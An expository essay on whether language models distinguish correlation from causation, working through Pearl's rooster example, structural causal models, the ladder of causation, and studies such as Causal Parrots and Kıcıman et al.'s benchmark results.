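# Correlation and causation in language models: stating the distinction and applying it

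## What the rooster test asks and what data can answer

Two variables are correlated, or associated, when they vary together, so that knowing one helps to predict the other. One variable causes another when changing the first from outside would change the second. Statistics courses teach early on that correlation does not imply causation. A common example is the rooster, which crows before sunrise every day but does not make the sun rise. Concluding that it does would be an example of the post hoc fallacy, which is inferring that X caused Y because X came before Y.

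Large language models readily repeat the maxim and answer correctly about the rooster. It is less clear whether they apply the distinction to unannotated data, meaning observations with no labels or text stating which variable causes which. A "rooster test" here means a set of questions that checks whether they do; it is not the name of an established benchmark. Grading such a test takes some care because, for many data sets, the correct answer is that the data are not enough to determine the causal relationship.

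### The rooster in causal inference

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who built a large part of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, did much to popularize the rooster example. *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 2009), the text of a public lecture from November 1996, opens with the remark that everyone understands the rooster does not cause the sunrise, yet even this simple fact is hard to translate into an equation. Pearl uses the example against the philosopher David Hume, who held that people call one thing the cause of another after seeing the two constantly together. Crowing and sunrise are constantly together, so regular succession is not enough to make one the cause of the other. If the crow did cause the sunrise, Pearl says, we could shorten the night by waking the rooster earlier. On this account, a causal claim describes what would happen if someone intervened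 to change something.

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Mackenzie list "the rooster's crow does not cause the sun to rise" among the convictions that ordinary algebra cannot express. Their companion example is a barometer. If its reading B tracks the air pressure P, one can write B = kP, and algebra equally allows P = B/k, even though the pressure moves the needle and not the reverse. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is more likely, but forcing the needle down does not change the weather. They also apply the rooster example to a single morning, saying that the sun would still have risen today if the rooster had stayed silent. Tugend wrote in a newspaper profile, *Judea Pearl explains 'Why'*, that even the most sophisticated program of the day could not tell whether the crowing makes the sun rise or the reverse.

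Real roosters fit the example fairly well. In *The highest-ranking rooster has priority to announce the break of dawn*, Shimmura, Ohashi and Yoshimura (2015) kept birds in a light-tight room and found that an internal clock made them start crowing about two hours before the lights came on. In an earlier experiment, reported by Scientific American, roosters kept in constant dim light for two weeks still crowed about every 23.7 hours, without a dawn to follow. The Earth's rotation is therefore a common cause of dawn and crowing. It makes the sun rise, and the daily cycle of light keeps the rooster's clock synchronized with the day. Crowing never causes dawn, but dawn does cause some crowing, because roosters also crow in response to light and to other roosters.

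### The same table for a rooster and a switch

Suppose someone keeps a record for 100 days, divides each day into 48 half-hours, and notes for each half-hour whether a rooster crowed just before it and whether the sun rose during it. Real roosters start crowing earlier than this, but the half-hour keeps the arithmetic simple. The record has 4,800 rows and 100 sunrises.

| | Sunrise | No sunrise | Total |
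|---|---|---|---|
| Crow just before | 95 | 95 | 190 |
| No crow | 5 | 4,605 | 4,610 |
| Total | 100 | 4,700 | 4,800 |

The probability of a sunrise given that one hears a crow, written P(sunrise | crow), is 95/190, or 0.50. Without a crow, it is 5/4,610, or about 0.001. Psychologists call the difference, here about 0.499, the contingency, or ΔP. The crow is an excellent predictor, since a sunrise is several hundred times more likely when one hears a crow than when one does not.

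Now suppose an experimenter tosses a coin before every half-hour and, depending on the result, either makes the rooster crow or keeps it quiet. The sun still rises in one half-hour out of 48, whichever way the coin lands. Setting a variable from outside like this is called an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X = x). P(sunrise | do(crow)) and P(sunrise | do(no crow)) are both 1/48, about 0.021, so the contingency falls to zero.

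The same four counts, with the columns relabeled X and Y, would arise from a faulty light switch that works half the time, where X is a press of the switch and Y is the light coming on. The light comes on after 95 of 190 presses, and a loose wire turns it on five times without a press. If the timing of the presses is unrelated to the state of the wiring, then pressing the switch does raise the probability of light from 0.001 to 0.50, and pressing it more often would produce more light.

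A structural causal model, or SCM, shows where the two stories part. It is a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: background variables that the model does not explain, the variables it does explain, one function for each of these, and a probability distribution over the background. For the rooster, let T equal 1 in the half-hour when the Earth's rotation brings up the sun and 0 otherwise. The models are then:

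- Rooster: Y ← T. X is 1 with probability 0.95 when T = 1, and with probability 95/4,700 (about 0.02) when T = 0.
- Switch: X is 1 with probability 190/4,800. Y is 1 with probability 0.50 when X = 1, and with probability 5/4,610 when X = 0.

Both models generate the table. To compute an intervention, one deletes the equation for X, sets X to the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pearl calls this operation surgery. In the rooster model, Y ← T is unchanged, so the answer stays at 1/48. In the switch model, Y follows the new value of X, and the answer is 0.50.

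Without further assumptions, the table leaves a wide range of possible values for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe a condition called consistency: a case that actually had X = 1 shows the outcome that X = 1 produces for that case. The 190 rows with X = 1 therefore contribute 95 cases of Y = 1. The outcomes that the other 4,610 rows would have had under X = 1 are unobserved, so anywhere from none to all of them could have been Y = 1. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) therefore lies between 95/4,800 and 4,705/4,800, or between 0.020 and 0.980. This range includes both the rooster's 0.021 and the switch's 0.50. Having a hundred times as many rows would make the estimates of the two bounds more precise but would not bring the bounds closer together.

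So no method used by a statistical program, scientist or language model can determine from those four counts whether X causes Y. The correct answer is "cannot tell", because at least two causal models fit the table perfectly but imply different results under intervention.

### Three rungs of questions

Pearl's ladder of causation ranks questions by what it takes to answer them. The rooster supplies an example for each rung:

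- Association, or seeing: having heard a crow, how likely is a sunrise in the next half-hour? (0.50)
- Intervention, or doing: if I make the rooster crow, how likely is a sunrise in the next half-hour? (1/48)
- Counterfactuals, or imagining: the rooster crowed and the sun rose; would it have risen had the rooster been silent? (Yes)

The difference between intervention and counterfactuals is easy to overlook, and Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a borrowed example. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip correctly. You guess heads and lose. On average, guessing heads instead of tails makes no difference, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won, so the counterfactual effect is $10,000. According to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, randomised trials can answer questions about intervention, but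 answering questions about counterfactuals requires structural equations or at least some of their properties.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", data from one rung do not determine the answers to questions on higher rungs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) starts from this result. Causal inference from observational data is still possible, but it requires some causal assumptions, a point philosophers express in the slogan "no causes in, no causes out". More computing power does not remove this requirement.

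*The Ladder of Causation*, by Pearl and Mackenzie, illustrates the theorem with an execution. A court orders it, a captain signals, two soldiers fire and the prisoner dies. In records of such executions, either all of these events happen or none do. No number of records would show what would happen if one soldier held his fire, because that has never occurred. Someone who knows who takes orders from whom can tell immediately that the other soldier's shot would still kill the prisoner.

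### What would make the cause identifiable

A causal quantity is identifiable when every model compatible with the data and the assumptions gives it the same value. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) similarly calls a whole causal graph (a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect) identifiable if only one causal structure matches the data. Neither is identifiable from the table of X and Y, but there are several ways to fix this.

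The most direct method is to intervene. Randomly pressing the switch, or randomly silencing the rooster, breaks any link between X and whatever used to determine it. Shimmura and colleagues recorded roosters in groups of four, each bird in its own cage within a shared room, and found that the timing of the top two birds' first crows had a correlation of 0.98 from morning to morning. A shared response to the lighting could have produced that. They then removed the top-ranking bird, and the period of the remaining birds' crowing got shorter in two groups and longer in one. Three groups is a small sample, but the intervention showed something that observation alone could not have, that a rooster's crow affects when other roosters crow.

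Data on further variables can also help, especially data on confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them correlate even if neither affects the other. Summer heat, for example, raises both ice-cream sales and crime. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work even without the programme, so the raw difference in employment overstates the programme's effect. Comparing enrolled and unenrolled people with the same education and motivation identifies the average effect if enrolment among such people is as good as random, but the enrolment data cannot verify that assumption.

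For the rooster, the missing column is the time of day. Suppose for simplicity that the sun always rises in the same half-hour. In the rows for that half-hour, the sun rose in all 95 where the rooster had crowed and all 5 where it hadn't. In all other rows the sun never rose, whether or not the rooster had crowed, so once the time is known, the crow doesn't help predict sunrise.

Even fixing T does not settle which causal graph is correct. Three graphs imply the pattern "X and Y correlate, but not once T is fixed": T causes both, X causes T which causes Y, or Y causes T which causes X. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and we cannot distinguish them by the independences in observational data. We rule out the chain from crow to clock to sunrise because we know that a rooster cannot set the time. With only two variables, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" imply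 no independences, so each can fit any table. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* notes that the direction may be recoverable for some sources of randomness. Recovering it requires assumptions about the form of the noise, which we cannot check with a table of four counts.

Observational data can sometimes reveal the direction of causation when the variables include a collider, which is a common effect of two others. Selecting cases by a collider can create a correlation between its causes. Suppose a farmer wakes only when a rooster crows or a lorry passes, and the two events are independent over all mornings. Among the mornings when he woke, if the rooster was silent, a lorry must have passed. The two causes are therefore independent at first and dependent after selection. A confounder or a chain produces the opposite pattern, so the difference can show which way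 causation runs. Selection can also mislead, because a data set that contains only selected cases can show correlations that don't exist in the full set of cases.

Sometimes the helpful variable is a mediator, which lies on the path from cause to effect, rather than a confounder or a collider. Pearl recalls the dispute over smoking, in which the tobacco industry's defenders proposed that a gene caused both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. Any data on smoking and cancer alone fit that explanation and the causal one equally well. But if smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only through smoking, then researchers who also measure tar can compute smoking's effect on cancer without an experiment.

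That leaves background knowledge, which is what people use to judge the rooster case. Nobody has run the coin-toss experiment on the sunrise or needs to, because people know what the sun is and that a bird can't affect it. Other mistaken causal claims look just as silly once someone knows the mechanism, but are less obviously wrong before then. Tim Maudlin's review of *The Book of Why* in Boston Review retells the story of islanders who thought fleas were good for the health because healthy people had fleas and sick people did not. The correlation was real, but it arose because fleas leave a feverish body.

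I think the main reason to be wary of the rooster question as a test of reasoning is that it seems to be about inference from data, but people answer it using what they know about astronomy.

### What a correct answer shows

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text, and it writes by choosing one continuation after another. In pretraining, its developers adjust billions of internal numbers so that these predictions match a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, such as worked causal problems. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. An out-of-distribution test uses items that differ systematically from the training examples, for instance in wording or variable names, to check whether the model learned a rule or a surface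 pattern.

The rooster test comes in four versions, and they measure different things.

With familiar names, the question is whether the rooster's crow causes the sunrise. A model that answers "no" has the fact available, but it may only be recalling it, since examples about roosters, barometers and ice cream are common in pretraining text. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports the charge that language models are "causal parrots", which recite causal knowledge from their training data. Pearl and Mackenzie considered a related worry about machines in general, that a program could pass a causal test by looking up stored answers. They replied that storing all the answers is infeasible, because ten yes-or-no variables already allow some 30 million questions. That reply works for a test that draws freely from all those questions, but not for a test consisting of one famous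 question, whose answer is easy to store. A wrong answer to the rooster question would be informative, but a right answer is almost worthless as evidence of reasoning, although it doesn't show that reasoning is absent either.

Using invented names prevents a model from answering by recall. The tester states that drelps correlate with vorns, and perhaps that the correlation vanishes once the number of quills is fixed, and asks what follows about causes. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test of this kind with more than 200,000 items about when one may validly infer causation from stated correlations. A model that does well across varied items can derive causal conclusions from premises and recognize when none follows. But the premises already state the correlations and independences, so the model doesn't have to find them in data.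 A model can also score well by learning how the items are phrased, so out-of-distribution tests are especially important for this version.

A model given raw data has to do that work itself. If it gets only the 4,800 rows of X and Y, it should report the strong association, state that the table does not settle the cause, and name what would. A model that responds to every table with "correlation is not causation" will appear to reason correctly about this one. To detect this habit, testers can present the same rows again and add that an experimenter chose the value of X at random in every row. The correct answer is then that X raises the probability of Y from about 0.001 to 0.50, and the disclaimer is a mistake. Testers can also use tables in which ΔP is zero to check whether the model claims a cause where there is not even a correlation. Success on a mixture of such tables would show that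 the model's verdict depends on the evidence, but not that the model makes the same check when its instructions are about something else.

In the remaining version, nobody mentions causation. A town supplies records of its fires and fire crews and asks for a budget that would reduce fire damage. Large crews and bad damage go together in such records because big fires draw more firefighters and destroy more property. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie joke that if people acted on conditional probabilities alone, cities would dismiss their firefighters to have fewer fires. A model that declines to cut the crews has applied the distinction without a cue, as most practical uses require. A single success is again weak evidence, though, because the firefighter example is nearly as familiar as the rooster one, and the content has to be unfamiliar for the result to count for much.

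A model that fails the unprompted version may not understand the distinction, or it may understand it but do what the user seemed to want. Giving the same model the same records and asking directly whether larger crews cause more damage would distinguish between these explanations.

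## The view that models recite causal statements from text

On the most sceptical reading of the rooster test, a language model answers by reproducing statements about causes from its training text, which contains an enormous number of them, and never works out what causes what. A defender of this view has to explain both why such a model cannot reason about causes and why it so often gives the right answer anyway. Judea Pearl supplied the first explanation in 2018 and much of the second in 2023.

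### Pearl's claim in 2018 and his revision in 2023

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie put the machine-learning programs of the day on the first rung of the ladder of causation because those programs fit a function to observations. Their example is a shop manager who wants to know how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect sales of dental floss. The shop's records may include periods when toothpaste cost twice as much, but toothpaste may have been scarce then, and every other shop may have raised its price too. If only this shop raised its price now, customers could go elsewhere. Pearl and Mackenzie concluded that deep-learning systems, which include language models, would never answer questions about interventions if they used only observational data and had no causal model.

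Pearl proposed a "mini-Turing test" as a check, in which a tester gives a machine a short story, in whatever encoding suits it, and asks causal questions that a person could answer. In his firing squad story, soldiers A and B both fire when they get a signal. If we see A fire, we can conclude that B fired too. If A decides to fire without a signal, the prisoner still dies, but B has probably not fired. A program that draws the same conclusion about B in both cases has not distinguished seeing from doing.

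Five years later, in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether ChatGPT had changed his assessment. Pearl said it had, and that he had overlooked the possibility that training text would contain causal information, which programs can cite "without experiencing any of the underlying data". He said the restrictions of the ladder no longer held because text may contain information from the second and third rungs. For example, if an article in the training data reports a randomised trial, the training data includes the result of an intervention.

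This does not refute the theorem behind the 2018 claim, but Pearl wrongly classified the training data as purely first-rung. He also put reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and adjusts to the results, at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn that one move wins more often than another, but he said it could not infer anything from this about a move it had never tried. Developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which is another reason the condition about first-rung data does not hold for them.

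### The firing squad test

Pearl tried the firing squad story on ChatGPT, asking what would have happened to the dead prisoner if the first soldier had not fired. The program began with remarks about the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it replied that the prisoner could still have died if the second soldier had received the signal and acted on it. Once told that each soldier always fires on the signal and that one shot is enough to kill, it gave an answer that Pearl graded A+. It concluded that the prisoner would still be dead and correctly called this a case of overdetermination, where an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

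This is weak evidence in both directions. Pearl knew the answer and kept prompting until he got it, which can make a program look better than it is. But the cautious second reply was reasonable, because the outcome is uncertain if a soldier might disobey or miss.

Pearl still held that ChatGPT has no causal model into which it could fit new knowledge. For a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure, he said, one would have to start prompting from scratch: "It won't generalize." In such a problem, a ministry might order a vaccination campaign, a district office passes on the order, and two nurses each give a child a dose that is enough for immunity. Would the child be immune if the first nurse had refused? Anyone who has understood the firing squad problem can answer at once. Pearl did not report trying such a problem, so his remark is a prediction.

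Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, report results that count against this view. Neuron diagrams, which the philosopher David Lewis popularized, show idealized cells that fire or stay silent depending on the cells connected to them, with no story attached. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini correctly identified causes in such diagrams, including in cases that philosophers dispute. A defender of the recital view can reply that philosophers have written most about the disputed cases, so the answers may have been in the training text.

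Pearl's later remarks are less definite about what models cannot do. In a 2024 conversation with Molak, *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, he said that language models copy the causal models of the people who wrote the text and mix them into a "salad" of associations. He did not know how the salad works and suggested experimenting with it as a black box, preferably on problems as small as the firing squad, where he knows the right answer. When Molak told him that models do much worse with abstract variables than with everyday objects, Pearl took this to mean that they have the "baby world" under control. In January 2026 he was still sceptical about where the technology leads. He and Harris discussed why language models won't produce artificial general intelligence in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026), which is a different claim from saying that they cannot answer causal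 questions.

### How a causal fact becomes a correlation between words

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) worked out formally how a program that learns only correlations could give correct causal answers. They wanted to know whether Pearl was right to dismiss large models as "castles in the air".

The main example is altitude and temperature. Higher places are colder, and one can learn that altitude is the cause either by inferring the direction from paired measurements, given suitable assumptions about the noise, or by reading an encyclopedia article that states it. Language models learn from text like that article. The training data of OPT, one of the models in the study, included more than 6 GiB of text from Wikipedia.

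The texts themselves can also be treated as data. Some contain the question of whether altitude affects temperature, and some contain the statement that it does. Neither causes the other, since editing the question in one book would not change the statement in another. Both exist because the atmosphere behaves as it does and people have written about it, so they correlate through a common cause, as crowing and sunrise do. A program that learns only which words go together can learn this correlation and correctly answer "yes" to this second-rung question.

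Zečević and colleagues call the process that generates such texts a meta-SCM, where SCM stands for structural causal model. If M₁ is an SCM of some part of the world, a second model, M₂, is meta with respect to M₁ when observations from M₂ are enough to answer questions about interventions in M₁. Here M₁ relates altitudes to temperatures, and M₂ produces sentences about both.

They work through a case with numbers. Across countries, chocolate consumption per person correlates with the number of Nobel laureates per 10 million people (r = 0.791), and national wealth is a plausible common cause. In a simplified version, three fair coins E₁, E₂ and E₃ each come up 0 or 1, with E₃ standing for wealth:

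- X = 1 (high chocolate consumption) when E₁ and E₃ are both 1.
- Y = 1 (many laureates) when E₂ and E₃ are both 1.

Overall, P(Y = 1) is 1/4. In countries with X = 1, E₃ must be 1, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 1/2. Forcing X to 1 does not affect the coins that determine Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/4. The meta-SCM has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph in which wealth affects both chocolate and laureates. Anyone who observes W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates and conclude that making people eat more chocolate would leave P(Y = 1) at 1/4.

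W does not contain the number 1/4, and a program that only recites would need text that did. Without such text, a program has to take the base rate of Y from ordinary data and apply the rule that changing X does not change a variable that X does not affect. A program that did this would be drawing a causal inference, using a graph that it got from text.

The paper then conjectures that f(Q) = A if and only if f(Q) minimizes training error, where f is the model, Q is a causal question and A is the answer that the meta-SCM supplies. On this account, a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact appeared in its training data and the correlation between question and fact was the best one to use under the training objective. This would explain why models give both right and wrong answers, since the text omits some facts and contains some false statements.

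The formula is weaker than that explanation, because a language model that worked out its answers from an internal causal model would also satisfy it, provided that doing so minimized training error. The conjecture is about recital only because it also requires that the fact appeared in the training data.

### The experiments

Zečević and colleagues argue that proving the conjecture would take three steps: identifying the meta-SCM behind the training text, showing that the causal facts are the best answers under the training objective, and showing that models give those answers. They considered the first two infeasible or at least extremely hard and tested only the third. That limits what the results can show, because a model that reasoned about causes would often give the same answers.

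The tests covered GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, and later GPT-4. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores don't show how newer models perform. The physics questions described simple scenes, such as a ball rolling off a table. The letter chains had the form "A causes B, B causes C; does A cause C?", with up to ten letters. The word chains used real phenomena, invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", or a mixture.

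| Model | Physics (36 questions) | Letter chains (20) | Word chains (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 61% | 45% | 33% |
| Luminous | 11% | 50% | 47% |
| OPT | 19% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 100% | 87% |

The three older models scored below 75% on the letter chains, the score they would have got by answering "yes" every time. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-3 rose to 100%, Luminous to 75% and OPT to 80%. With some sets of examples, however, Luminous and OPT gave the same answer to every question.

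The older models' answers also depended heavily on phrasing. When asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, GPT-3 chose the metal. When the prompt was instead the claim that the metal is heavier, followed by "is what most people say, but in reality", GPT-3 correctly continued that they weigh the same. The added words contain no information about weight, but they resemble the way texts introduce a trick question.

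GPT-4's results are harder to explain as recital. The authors suspected, but could not prove, that its training data included the physics and letter-chain questions, because an earlier version of their paper was online. They did not raise this suspicion about the word chains. Six of those used invented words, and without worked examples GPT-3 got none of the six right and GPT-4 got them all. No encyclopedia states what a Quab causes, but GPT-4 could have learned the pattern "X causes Y, Y causes Z, so X causes Z" from text. Applying that pattern to new terms is already more than repeating a fact, though the evidence for it here is only six questions.

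Another experiment asked questions that models could answer from recall alone. The researchers took six small causal graphs from existing data sets and asked, for every pair of variables and in both directions, whether one caused or was related to the other. They used five wordings of the question and supplied no measurements. GPT-4 did no better overall than GPT-3. Its graph for a set of health variables differed from the accepted one by 6.2 arrows on average, compared with 4.0 for GPT-3. Changing only the wording could change GPT-3's graph considerably. The researchers concluded that models may be causal parrots but "underwhelming" ones. A simpler conclusion is that poor recall does little to support the theory that recall explains the models' successes.

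In one of the six graphs, a burglar alarm causes two neighbours, John and Mary, to phone. GPT-4 often replied that it knew nothing about them and could not say whether they would call. The score for this graph was left out because there was no clear way to grade such replies. But "cannot tell" is a sensible answer when the question is asked out of context, and a grading scheme that doesn't allow it cannot measure whether a model can identify causal questions that lack an answer.

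Finally, the authors built a program that looks up its answers. They took 16,567 cause-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, wrote each as a sentence in five wordings, and added versions with cause and effect swapped. An OpenAI model turned every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers used to measure how similar two sentences are. To decide, for example, whether driving style affects the remaining fuel, the program found the most similar stored sentence and answered yes if its cause and effect were in the right order and no if they were swapped.

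The program was right for four of the five wordings. For the fifth, the closest match was the swapped sentence "lack of fuel causes driving". For smoking and cancer it was right all five times. Where the authors could not find a related fact in ConceptNet, the program's answers were as unreliable as the models' own. Looking up sentences can therefore produce correct causal answers when the relevant fact is stored, but this does not show that language models work the same way. When the question changed from whether two things are related to whether one causes the other, all the models gave more answers that ran in one direction only, while the lookup program mostly did not. The authors acknowledge that the models may have learned the difference between the two kinds of question "on a causal level".

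### Whether training on associations rules out a causal model

Zečević and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that language models are not causal. The models learn from text rather than physical measurements, they contain no explicit causal assumptions, and the theorem about the ladder of causation rules out causal inference from purely observational data. The theorem is the most rigorous of these reasons, but Zečević and colleagues also found a way around it, because text can contain the causal assumptions.

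In pretraining, a model learns to estimate the conditional probability of the next word, so its training objective is associational. The trained model could still represent causes, because the objective measures only how good the predictions are, not how the model arrives at them.

Suppose a story describes a firing squad of three soldiers, one of whom unknowingly has a blank cartridge, and the text stops just before the reader learns whether the prisoner would have lived if the second soldier had refused to fire. Recalling sentences about firing squads would help a model somewhat in predicting the next word, but working out that at least one of the other two soldiers has a live round would help more. Researchers have begun to study whether training produces models that do this, using transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) that they train from scratch.

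The theorem concerns which causal answers the data determine, so it does not show that such a model is impossible. A person looking at the table of crows and sunrises can have both the rooster model and the switch model in mind but lack the data to choose between them.

The philosopher Justin Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, makes a different objection to Pearl's 2018 argument. He grants that causal relations are unobservable, but argues that a program can observe the word "cause" in its training text as easily as the word "red". Let x mean that a text describes a firing squad and y that it contains counterfactual language. A first-rung system can learn P(y | x) and use it to answer questions, so no theoretical barrier prevents it from passing Pearl's test. Tiehen considers this a fault in the test, because the system would depend entirely on people who can act and imagine,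 and who have written down the results. He borrows Ada Lovelace's phrase that a machine has "no pretensions to originate anything".

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Tiehen uses the same point to explain away good scores on tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. He assumes that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, and cites a 2023 interview in which he says Pearl extended that limit to them. But Pearl revised his view in that interview, saying that the ladder's restrictions did not hold for text, and based his remaining doubts on the lack of a causal model.

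Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on days when the local church had prayed for it within the past month. The economists who studied the records think droughts explain this, because in that region a long dry spell makes rain more likely and also makes people pray. Tiehen argues that a chatbot could produce prayers for rain on all the right occasions without grasping the difference between prayer causing rain and drought leading to both.

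That is possible, but it is hard to see which answer could prove him wrong. If the chatbot explained that praying when there is no drought would not bring rain, he could attribute that to statistics about words too. He does say what would impress him for theory of mind. He expects such a useful ability to show up everywhere, not only when a researcher sets a quiz. If the same standard applies to causation, the most important version of the rooster test is the one in which nobody mentions causes.

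The economist Gary Smith, in Mind Matters' *Illusions* (2025), argues that computers struggle to separate causation from correlation because they have no idea how their data relate to the real world. Little of his evidence tests this, and the essay contains no controlled test of causal judgement. He asked GPT-5 six times to explain Will Rogers's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. It failed five times, but the joke is about averages, not causes. He also shows a drawing of a possum with labelled body parts, and reports that ten fully AI-powered investment funds returned an average of −1.5% a year, against 8.55% for the S&P 500 index. Funds can do badly for many reasons, and he doesn't say whether these used language models.

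### What the recital view implies for the rooster test

If recital means retrieving stated facts and familiar patterns of wording, one should expect roughly the following:

- With familiar names, models are right about roosters and barometers. Their mistakes come from false statements in the training text or from unusual phrasing.
- With invented names, models succeed when an item resembles a textbook exercise and fail when testers reword it. Fine-tuning does not remove the problem. Zečević and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model learns correlations among the causal facts in its new training data, in which case its scores should rise on similar items and fall on out-of-distribution tests.
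- With raw data and meaningless column names, there is nothing relevant to recall except the maxim that correlation is not causation. A reciting model therefore repeats it for every table, even one from a randomised experiment. If the columns have familiar names, it follows the names even when the numbers contradict them.
- When nobody mentions causes, a model warns against cutting fire crews, because many texts do. Given unfamiliar records with the same structure, it recommends cutting whatever goes together with the damage.

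In Pearl's looser "salad" version of the view, models recombine causal patterns from many texts. This version allows for some success on new problems, which makes it easier to defend but harder to distinguish from the view that models reason. The clearest remaining difference is Pearl's prediction that a model will not carry a solution over to a new story with the same causal structure.

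## The view that models learn causal reasoning from text

People who think language models learn to reason about causes expect Pearl's prediction to fail. They accept that training text contains a huge number of causal facts, but they think a model can also learn from that text a general way to work out effects.

Their best argument is that scientific papers, repair manuals and bug reports record what someone changed, what happened next and why. As with the firing squad story, a program can often predict such text better by working out the effect of the change than by recalling similar sentences. Training rewards better predictions, so it may produce a procedure for working out effects. Unlike a stored fact, such a procedure would also apply to causes that no text mentions.

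The argument shows only that training could produce such a procedure. To find out whether it does, some researchers have studied commercial models' answers, and others have trained small networks on data they control completely.

### Judging causes from their names

The most striking early scores come from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on the Tübingen benchmark. The benchmark has 108 pairs of variables, such as the age of an abalone (a sea snail) and the weight of its shell. It includes measurements of both variables, from which a program is meant to infer which one is the cause. The researchers instead gave the models only the variables' names and asked whether it was more likely that changing A changes B or that changing B changes A.

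GPT-4 got 96% of the pairs right, or 97% when similar pairs are given less weight. The best program that used the measurements had reached 83%. Several older GPT models scored about 50%, which is chance. GPT-4 also chose the right direction for 96% of 475 cause-effect pairs from a medical graph of nerve damage and pain.

These were different tasks, though. The statistical programs had only the measurements and assumptions about noise, while GPT-4 could use the knowledge that a heavier shell does not make an abalone older, much as people use astronomy to answer the rooster question. The scores therefore show that GPT-4 had a large amount of usable causal knowledge, which is valuable because scientists normally have to supply such knowledge themselves when they draw a causal graph. But the scores are not evidence that GPT-4 could find a cause in data, and Kıcıman and colleagues acknowledge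 that the models ignored the data. The benchmark also has a correct direction for every pair, so a model never has to answer "neither" or "cannot tell".

The researchers checked whether GPT-4 had memorised the benchmark by showing it the start of each row and asking for the rest, including the causal direction. It filled in 61% of the missing cells correctly and completed 25% of the rows without error, so the benchmark was almost certainly in its training data. They then collected 67 new pairs from books published after the models' training data ended in September 2021. GPT-4 scored 98.5% on these and GPT-3.5 scored 80.3%. Recall of the benchmark therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the models could still have recalled the facts. For example, the pair of ambient temperature and battery capacity came from a book published in 2022, but engineers had written about that relation long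 before.

Whole graphs are harder, because a model must also decide which pairs have no direct link. A common measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model omits arrows or adds false ones. On a graph of 11 COVID-19 variables that experts published in February 2022, GPT-4 scored 0.73, slightly above the best model's 0.68 on the older pain graph.

Amit Sharma, who co-wrote that paper, later co-wrote a more sceptical one, *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025). It found that a model could fill in every arrow of three popular benchmark graphs when given only the benchmark's name and the list of variables. A method based on a language model scored 0.93 on one of these graphs, Asia, but only 0.54 on a recent graph of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease. Some of that drop may be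 due to the Alzheimer's graph rather than the model, because the five experts who built the graph disagreed substantially and kept any arrow that two of them supported. Using the model's graph as a starting point for a statistical program raised the score to 0.67, which suggests that variable names and measurements carry different information.

Frequency in the training text also matters a great deal. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, studied OLMo, a small model with searchable training text. That text states that smoking causes lung cancer 13,652 times and makes the reverse claim 99 times. OLMo answered causal questions more accurately when the text stated the relation more often. To rule out other explanations, the researchers invented 100 causal relations between things like "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each into documents up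 to 1,000 times, and fine-tuned OLMo on the result. Accuracy again rose with frequency, and the correlation was strong (r = 0.97). The recital view predicts this result for questions that contain only names.

Kıcıman and colleagues have better evidence from questions that tell a short story. GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of counterfactual questions about everyday physics, logic and common sense, 20 points above the previous best. It also identified necessary and sufficient causes with over 86% accuracy, both in 15 commonly used stories and in new ones written to avoid memorisation. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and sufficient if it would have produced the outcome alone. If two soldiers in a firing squad each fire a fatal shot, each shot is sufficient and neither is necessary. Getting this right in a new story takes more than a list of which things cause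 which, though a model could still answer some questions using patterns from similar stories.

### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Learning is passive when the learner does not act, while data are observational when nobody set the variables. Someone who reads the log of the coin-toss experiment on the rooster therefore learns passively, but from interventional data. Sceptics often argue that language models can learn only correlations because they learn passively, but this confuses passive learning with learning from observational data.

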